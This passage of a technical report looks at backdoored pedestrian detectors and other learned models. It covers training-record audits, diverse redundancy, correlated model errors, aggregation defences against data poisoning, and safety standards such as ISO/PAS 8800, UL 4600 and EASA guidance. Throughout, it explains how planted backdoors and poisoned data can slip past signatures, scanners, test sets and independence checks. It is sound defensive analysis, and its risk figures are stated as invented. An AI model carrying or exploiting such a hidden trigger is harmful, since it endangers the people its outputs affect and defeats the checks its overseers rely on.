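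A training record cannot reveal poison in a declared dataset, because following the declared procedure on poisoned data produces a backdoored model and an accurate record. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit makes it possible to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. This is right, but the audit would not detect poison in the published data. Somebody reading 250 tokens a minute without a break would need about 3,000 years to finish their 400 billion tokens. Software can search much faster, but it may not recognise the poison. In one attack described earlier, every photograph was genuine and only some of the labels were wrong.

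### What the records are worth to the fleet

The company with the driverless fleet put the chance of a backdoor in its pedestrian detector at 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 in a million. To show what records could do, suppose the company divides that figure as follows. Both the figure and the division are invented.

- 400 for tampering by the supplier or its staff, including concealed data, edited weights and chosen random numbers
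- 250 for tampering by whoever pretrained the model
- 200 for poisoned public data
- 100 for a malicious compiler
- 50 for tampering during delivery

Each check removes the part of the risk that it covers.

| What the company has checked | Chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| The supplier's signature | 1 in 1,050 |
| Also an exact replay of the supplier's training, with a seed the supplier couldn't choose | 1 in 1,800 |
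| Also an exact replay of the pretraining | 1 in 3,300 |
| Also the compiler, by reading its source and applying Wheeler's method | 1 in 5,000 |

The signature hardly changes the figure, because the company's main worry is the party that signs. A Level 3 record from an outside build service does more, but the company then has to trust the service. With hardware attestation, the company has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the chip. Both can still help, because a dishonest supplier would need an accomplice or a way to break the protection. How much they lower the figure depends on the company's evidence about the build service or the chip's maker.

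Replaying the training exactly gives the best reason to lower the figure, provided the company does it itself or has at least one honest auditor. The company may be able to afford this for a pedestrian detector, which could be closer in size to Srivastava and colleagues' image classifier than to a large language model. The supplier would have to hand over its data and code, and the company could treat a refusal as a failed audit.

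Even if every record is in order, the 1 in 5,000 chance of a backdoor from poisoned data remains. Attackers who can no longer tamper with the training may also turn to poisoning, which would raise that chance. But scanners are most likely to catch backdoors planted through poisoning, because the attacker doesn't control the training. If a scanner caught nine in ten of these backdoors, a clean scan would lower the chance from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

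## Redundancy with independently sourced models

A company that can't rule out a backdoor in its detector can try to keep a single backdoor from causing harm. It buys a second detector from another supplier, runs both on every scene, and has the vehicle act cautiously when they disagree. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from one detector then causes harm only if it also hides the pedestrian from the other. Engineers call this diverse redundancy, and they have used it against ordinary software faults since at least the 1980s.

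### Comparing, voting and monitoring

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that compared the outputs of two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs gave different results.

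Both arrangements need a safe fallback action. A train can wait at a red signal, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. On a city street, the car can brake whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, so a backdoor that makes one detector miss the pedestrian won't prevent braking if the other detector still works.

Where stopping is dangerous or expensive, a company can run three models and follow the majority. At least two must be free of the backdoor, because two backdoored models can outvote the third. The company also still needs a fallback. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) point out in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* that a majority vote gives no output when three networks read a sign three different ways. They instead combined the networks' stated probabilities, giving more weight to networks whose mistakes were less dangerous.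 This made sign recognition more robust to adversarial examples, but they didn't test it on backdoors.

The third arrangement puts a simple conventional program in charge of the learned component. For example, the program might brake whenever radar measures an object close ahead. Its code could still contain a backdoor, as XZ Utils did, but it has no weights to hide one in, and engineers can verify it against a written specification. However, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns that if such a monitor relies on the learned detector's list of objects, it gives no protection when the detector misses a pedestrian, so it needs its own way of sensing the road.

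A monitor without machine learning can form only a crude picture of the road, and braking doesn't prevent every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. They consider a monitor without machine learning more suitable for a vehicle confined to a fixed area.

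For cars on public roads, they suggest combining the arrangements, as nuclear plants do with a control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. In a car, the main learned system might recognise a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstacle and stop hard, but a second learned system could avoid the hard stop by changing lanes earlier. Because the safety claim depends on the brake and the second learned system only makes hard stops less frequent, that system needs only modest independence from the first.

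### The arithmetic of a shared source

If each of two detectors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, and these chances are independent, the chance that both contain one is 1 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's risk comes from something both suppliers use, such as a public dataset. If b is the chance of a backdoor in one detector and β is the shared fraction of that risk, the chance that both have one is about

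βb + [(1 − β)b]².

With b at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 1 in 9,900, and the first term, which comes from the shared source, accounts for more than 99% of it. A third detector trained on the same dataset would barely help, because the same poisoned data could compromise all three.

The hypothetical breakdown of the fleet's risk in the discussion of training records gives a more detailed estimate. Detectors from two unrelated suppliers wouldn't share the risks from the supplier or from delivery, but they might share those from a pretrained model (250 in a million), public data (200 in a million) and a compiler (100 in a million). The table is based on the assumption that a backdoor in a shared source always reaches both detectors.

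| What the two suppliers share | Chance that both detectors have a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, public data and compiler | 1 in 1,800 |
| Public data and compiler | 1 in 3,300 |
| Public data only | 1 in 5,000 |
| Nothing | 1 in a million |

The first three figures match those for replaying the supplier's training, then replaying the pretraining, then checking the compiler. Separate suppliers protect against the same risks without having to hand over their data or code. Using separate data also protects against poisoned public datasets, which a training record can't reveal.

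Both backdoors must also respond to the same scene. Two independent attackers would be unlikely to choose the same trigger pattern, so even two backdoored detectors might never miss the same pedestrian. But if both detectors were trained on the same poisoned dataset, they can learn the same trigger.

A single attacker might also reach both suppliers. Unlike accidental faults, backdoors are planted deliberately, and an attacker who learns that the vehicle has two detectors has a reason to target both. Suppose the first detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor. If whoever planted it has a 1 in 100 chance of planting one in the second, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000, ten times what it would be if the backdoors were independent.

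If a tenth of the risk is shared and the pattern is shown once per 10,000 miles, the fleet's expected failure rate under attack falls from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁸ per mile. This tenfold improvement is useful but much smaller than the thousandfold improvement that independence would have given.

### Do separately built programs fail separately?

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on conventional software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, all from one specification, that decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Twenty-three of them were right more than 99.9% of the time.

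If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that doesn't require the programmers to share anything. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

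E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both detectors fail if their failures are independent, and the variance is the increase caused by uneven difficulty. For example, suppose 1% of street scenes are hard, each detector fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each detector's failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent, both would fail on one scene in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²).

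In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance. It is smaller if the methods tend to fail on different inputs, as a camera and a radar might. It can also be negative, and the pair then fails together less often than independence predicts. But in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

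They also argue that diversity is worth having even without full independence. When Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But the results varied a lot, and some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

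*Odds Law* gives a formula for what such correlation costs a vote: *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that n models whose errors have an average correlation of γ are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand models are worth about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. Models that interpret images show the same pattern, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimated that 17 of them were worth fewer than three.

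Buying models from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But votes by the most independent group weren't always the most accurate, because weaker models make more mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

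These studies measure accidental errors, mostly by language models, so they don't show how likely two detectors are to share a backdoor. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, some of the correlation arises because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. A pedestrian beside a printed poster may not be hard for a clean detector, so this source of correlation may not apply to backdoors. The studies are better evidence against multiplying two detectors' ordinary failure rates to estimate how often both fail, and EASA's guidance also warns about correlated errors.

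Shared errors can still help a buyer discover that two models have a common origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published link between the two. A buyer who saw this in two supposedly independent detectors should ask whether one derives from the other. Low agreement is weaker evidence of independence, since a small amount of poisoned training data common to both could plant the same backdoor in two otherwise different models.

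### What "independent" suppliers share

Two suppliers may have different owners and engineers but still use the same:

- public image collections
- pretrained model, which can pass a backdoor to every model that others build from it
- training library or compiler
- labelling firm.

The labelling firm may be the easiest to overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them. If that system has a backdoor that makes it leave pedestrians near a certain pattern unlabelled, both suppliers' detectors could learn to miss such pedestrians, even though the photographs are genuine.

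AI coding tools may be another source of shared faults. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain. The programs' failures coincided even more on unusual inputs. A company that has one AI model write two "independent" monitors should therefore expect them to share faults.

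The buyer can ask each supplier for a list of its datasets, pretrained models, tools and subcontractors, then compare the two. Each item on both lists adds to β. The comparison can't reveal a shared source that either supplier has left out or doesn't know about.

### Redundancy during training

A company can also use redundancy during training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie et al., 2025) describes a method that divides training into short runs and repeats some of them with several cloud providers. Honest providers return similar models, while one planting a backdoor returns a noticeably different one. In an experiment where half the providers planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of them. It assumes that the providers don't cooperate or plant identical backdoors. It also can't detect poison in the company's own data, because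 every honest provider would train on it.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) deal with poisoned data by using a hash function to assign each training example to one of k separate parts. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote. Since a poisoned example goes into only one part, it can change at most one vote.

Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Each poisoned example can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The answer therefore can't change if the number of inserted examples, m, satisfies

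m < (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

If 38 of 50 models detect a pedestrian and 12 don't, the lead is 26, so 12 poisoned examples can't change the answer, but 13 could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the hash may move the altered version to a different part.

Under the guarantee, poisoning can't change the answer the models would have given to an image after clean training, even if the image contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors among the attacks it covers, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without the poison. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like for the guarantee to hold.

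Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from much less of it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted images. That guarantee needs a lead of about 1,000 votes, and so at least 1,000 models, which leaves each model about 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they could guarantee half the answers against only nine inserted images. Photographs are harder to learn from a small sample, so the developer can't split the data as finely.

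*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models instead of just one. Further gains may be limited, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible, if its conjecture is right and the models learn from their data as efficiently as possible.

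A pedestrian detector would need at least 500 models to withstand 250 poisoned images, and the vehicle would have to run them all. The models also couldn't start from the same pretrained model, because that would reintroduce a common source. The guarantee covers only poisoned data, so it wouldn't protect against a dishonest supplier who edited the weights of every model.

### False alarms and lost availability

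Redundancy also makes a vehicle stop needlessly more often. Suppose each detector falsely reports a pedestrian once per 10,000 miles, and the two do so at different times. With one detector, the fleet brakes needlessly 10,000 times a year. With two, either of which can trigger the brakes, it does so 20,000 times. Requiring both to agree would remove most of these stops, but a single backdoored detector could then once again prevent a vehicle from braking for a pedestrian.

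Waiting briefly to see whether a disagreement clears up, as the A310 did, reduces false alarms but delays the reaction. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres in one second. Software that tries to reconcile the disagreement can also fail. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona. Its sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified the victim at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Because the label kept changing, the car never correctly predicted the victim's path.

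An attacker can also exploit the fallback. If either detector can stop the car, a backdoor in one of them can block a street by making it report an imaginary pedestrian. With two independent detectors, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is about 2 in 1,000, twice the chance for a single detector. The company accepts a higher risk of blocked streets in return for a lower risk of missed pedestrians.

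A second version also costs money and can make engineering harder. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps protect against mistakes in the requirements.

But disagreements can also help the company find a backdoor. If one detector misses a pedestrian and the other doesn't, the vehicle can save the images. It would then capture the trigger the first time someone used the printed pattern, and engineers could test that pattern on both detectors. They would still have to find those images among the ordinary disagreements, and a backdoor that both detectors shared would cause no disagreement.

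## What ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA guidance ask for

Safety engineers accept that testing will miss some faults, so they don't rely on it alone. Nobody can run flight software long enough to show that it hardly ever fails, so aviation standards set out how carefully people must develop it. Engineers rate each part by the harm its failure could cause, from A (loss of the aircraft) down to E (no effect on safety). Parts with higher ratings need more reviews and more checking by people who didn't write them. The design also matters, because a fault does less harm if an independent part can take over.

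The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 extends this approach to learned components. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report describes two ways to verify a trained model. Engineers can study the model until they understand its behaviour, which is generally harder, or they can judge it indirectly from how its developers built it. The report concentrates on the indirect method because tests of a learned component are not always complete.

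Careful development reduces mistakes, but someone can plant a backdoor deliberately while following every step of the process. Independent review is a better obstacle because the attacker has to fool a second person. In XZ Utils, Jia Tan avoided that review by becoming a maintainer who could change the code directly.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (December 2024), covers AI in safety-related functions of cars. According to the introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast for ISO to specify in detail what makes the risk acceptably low. ISO therefore gives principles for building a project-specific assurance argument, which would form part of the vehicle's safety case.

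ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses people in fog.

A backdoor doesn't fit either category well. The invented fleet's detector runs on working hardware and meets its accuracy target. If it missed a pedestrian beside the printed pattern, an engineer would probably record a weakness of the second kind and estimate how often such scenes occur. That estimate would be far too low if somebody was deliberately putting up posters of the pattern.

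The contents list shows where a company could deal with the problem. The uses in the last column are suggestions and don't come from ISO.

| Clause | Subject | Possible use against a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | Chains of cause and effect, and classes of root cause | List deliberate tampering as a cause |
| 8 | Assurance arguments, kinds of evidence, numerical targets | State the assumption that there is no backdoor, and justify it |
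| 11.4.3 | Safety analysis of datasets | Trace who supplied and labelled the images |
| 12 | Verification and validation, including virtual and physical tests | Measure ordinary failures, and test for known kinds of trigger |
| 14 | Field data, repeated review of the argument, retraining and re-approval | Treat every update as a new opportunity for an attacker |
| 15 | Confidence in development frameworks and tools | Check the training library and the compiler |

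The August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) has more detailed annex headings. One annex includes examples of "assurance claim points", which are places in an argument where the writer justifies trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A company could use one to justify the assumption that nobody tampered with the training data.

None of the clause titles in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions security or attacks, and none of the five related publications listed in its introduction is a security standard. The car industry deals with attacks under a separate cybersecurity engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434. So a company that follows both documents must itself add its security findings to the assurance argument.

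### UL 4600 and the argued safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition, which UL (2023) published on 17 March 2023, requires the company to build a safety case and provides lists of topics to consider, called prompt elements. UL's published scope describes these lists as incomplete and the requirements as a whole as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

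If the vehicle can't cope with an item on a list, the company has to argue that the risk is still acceptable. Often the company does this by keeping the vehicle out of the situation, and it must then also argue that this exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow. Snow that wasn't forecast may still fall during a trip, so the company argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough.

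This kind of argument is sound for snow but not for the fleet's printed pattern, because the pattern stops being rare once somebody decides to use it.

UL 4600 covers incorrect training data, defects in tools and malicious physical acts. It leaves out the details of information security, apart from a general requirement for a Security Plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. In the attack on the fleet, holding up the poster is a physical act that the safety case should cover, while altering the detector's weights is an information security matter for the Security Plan. UL 4600 leaves most of that plan's content to the company.

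Companies that use UL 4600 also track field data through safety performance indicators, which warn them when an assumption in the safety case may be false. The fleet's company could count pedestrians that the radar picked up and the detector missed. This count would not reveal the backdoor while it was dormant. If somebody showed the pattern 10,000 times a year, the count would rise by about 27 a day, provided that the radar picked up those pedestrians. It would give little warning of a backdoor triggered by a date.

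### EASA's objectives for attacks on learned components

The European aviation regulator's guidance goes further into attacks on training. EASA set it out in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, which covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect. Three of its objectives concern information security:

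- IS-01: identify the security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning.
- IS-02: document how to reduce them.
- IS-03: verify that the chosen controls reduce them to an acceptable level.

For IS-01, EASA suggests that applicants consider three attacks. In evasion, the attacker makes small changes to the inputs. In poisoning, the attacker alters data to change the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. In an oracle attack, the attacker learns about the model by sending it carefully chosen inputs. The description of poisoning covers altered training images, but not weights edited or random numbers chosen by a supplier. EASA also refers applicants to a longer list of threats from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

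For IS-03, EASA cites STRIP, the image-blending check, as one way to verify robustness against poisoning before a model enters service. At that stage the fleet's company has only its own test images, and none of them shows the printed pattern. STRIP would therefore give much the same result whether or not the detector had the backdoor, so the chance of a backdoor would stay at about 1 in 1,000.

EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has been "proved to be effective in all cases", and expects that protection may weaken faster than in conventional aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to aim for systems that fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

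This aim suits defense against backdoors well, because the designer doesn't have to find the backdoor or guess the trigger. But a backdoored detector that misses a pedestrian reports no error, so the vehicle needs an independent way to detect the failure.

EASA also expects a monitor that detects inputs outside the conditions the model was designed for. Such a monitor might flag a strange printed pattern, but it would be less likely to flag a trigger made of three ordinary objects that each appear in the training images.

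### Redundancy and the limit on critical uses

EASA warns applicants who duplicate a function to make sure they get the improvement they expect, for example by checking that the two items' errors are uncorrelated. This is good advice for ordinary faults.

The check can't reveal a shared backdoor, however. Suppose two detectors each fail on 1 in 1,000 street scenes, independently of each other. In a million test scenes, they should fail together about once. If both learned the same backdoor from a poisoned public dataset, they should still fail together about once, because none of the test scenes contains the trigger. The company would conclude that the detectors' errors were uncorrelated, but it would have shown this only for the errors it measured.

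EASA's strictest limit applies regardless of test results. For now, EASA will accept only applications in which the learned component contains no items rated A or B, or with the equivalent ratings for air traffic systems. It set this limit because it has little operating experience with the guidance and because applicants lack methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels. The limit restricts the harm a hidden fault can do, whether or not somebody planted it. EASA plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

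### Aviation rules still in preparation

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities.

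Under the same paper's principle for AI-based tools, a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By this reasoning, an AI system that labels millions of training images would need qualification, because nobody checks every label.

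In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more automated operations, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The joint committee began work in 2019, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

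### The dormant fault in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Of these documents, TR 5469 describes a backdoor most clearly, although it doesn't use the word. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition explains that developers often rent other companies' computers to train a model. An attacker can then manipulate the training data so that the network behaves correctly on normal test data and passes the developer's own tests, but still contains dormant problems, such as neurons that normal training doesn't activate.

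The suggested defence is to remove neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, then lightly retrain the network on protected data. But a backdoor can use neurons that the detector needs for ordinary scenes, and retraining on clean images strengthened the dormant backdoor that Li and colleagues planted.

TR 5469 allows engineers to calculate a confidence interval for the error rate only if the test data are similar enough to what the system will encounter in use. It also suggests including rare but dangerous events in the test data more often than they occur in use, in proportion to their risk. Testers can do this for a known hazard, such as a child running into the road, but they can't add extra examples of a backdoor trigger without knowing what it is.

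The advice on redundancy includes using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. All of these make it harder for one attacker to reach both networks. But TR 5469 also asks engineers who rely on redundancy to demonstrate through simulation that the networks have no common-cause failures. A simulation that doesn't contain the trigger can't rule out a backdoor that both networks share.

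Under one passage on adversarial attacks, a company may sometimes leave out protection if the only people an attack could harm are those able to carry it out. The fleet's company can't use this exception, because a stranger with a poster would endanger other people.

A note in TR 5469 also limits the whole discussion to keeping a system safe even under an AI-specific attack. It doesn't address how to control the malicious action itself.

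### A European draft that names backdoors

CEN/CLC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) is a draft cybersecurity standard for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The European standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it in January 2027, so its text may still change. The draft defines model poisoning as deliberate manipulation of a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pretrained components, and notes that this can introduce backdoors. Unlike EASA's description of poisoning, this definition covers edited weights and tampered pretrained models.

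The draft's contents list has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling both data poisoning and model poisoning, and another on testing resistance to poisoning. According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

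The text also describes the goal as resilience against "unauthorized third parties". This phrase clearly covers an outsider who poisons a public dataset, but it is less clear whether it covers a supplier's employee who abuses permission to change the weights. The inclusion of pretrained components suggests that a provider should at least examine the components it buys.

### The gap between safety and security standards

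Safety standards deal mainly with unintentional faults, while security standards deal with attackers. An attacker plants a backdoor in a learned component, but the backdoor then behaves like a hidden fault, so the safety and security teams can each reasonably expect the other to handle it.

Suppose the fleet's safety engineers report, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.09 missed pedestrians per 100 million miles, assuming that nobody has tampered with the detector. The security engineers list poisoning as a threat, confirm that the supplier signed the model, and record the remaining risk as low. Both reports may follow their standards, but neither includes the expected failure rate under attack, which is about nine times the safety engineers' upper bound. Calculating it requires the security team's estimate of the chance of a backdoor and the safety team's knowledge of the consequences of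 a missed pedestrian.

TR 5469 warns that the two aims can also conflict. For example, letting either of two detectors stop the vehicle protects pedestrians but makes it easier for an attacker to block a street.

A fair defence of ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 is that detailed rules about backdoors would soon be out of date, while an open-ended argument lets an assessor ask about any threat. EASA's use of STRIP shows the danger of naming a particular technique. But an open-ended argument helps only if someone asks about backdoors, and a company can complete a long list of safety topics without anyone asking who trained the detector.

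None of these documents treats passing tests as proof that a model has no backdoor, so the research doesn't contradict their general approach. It does conflict with them on particular kinds of evidence.

| Document | Status, and the text compared here | Evidence it accepts against a planted fault | Conflict with the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024; introduction and clause titles | A project-specific argument, with support from dataset analysis, tests, field data and confidence in tools | No direct conflict, but tests and field data say little about a dormant backdoor |
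| UL 4600 | Published 2023; scope | An argued safety case and a Security Plan | An argument that a condition is rare fails if an attacker can choose when it occurs |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, 2024; safety and security objectives | Documented threats, controls that the applicant has verified, and redundant items with uncorrelated errors | STRIP needs an input with the trigger, and two models with uncorrelated test errors can share a backdoor |
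| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published technical report, 2024; main text | Control of data and development, removal of inactive neurons, light retraining, and diverse models compared in simulation | Backdoors can use active neurons, some grow stronger with retraining, and a simulation without the trigger can't expose a shared one |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, May 2026; introduction, definitions and clause titles | Measures against data and model poisoning, and tests of resistance to poisoning | Results for the attacks in a test may not carry over to others, as BAIT's uneven detection rates showed |
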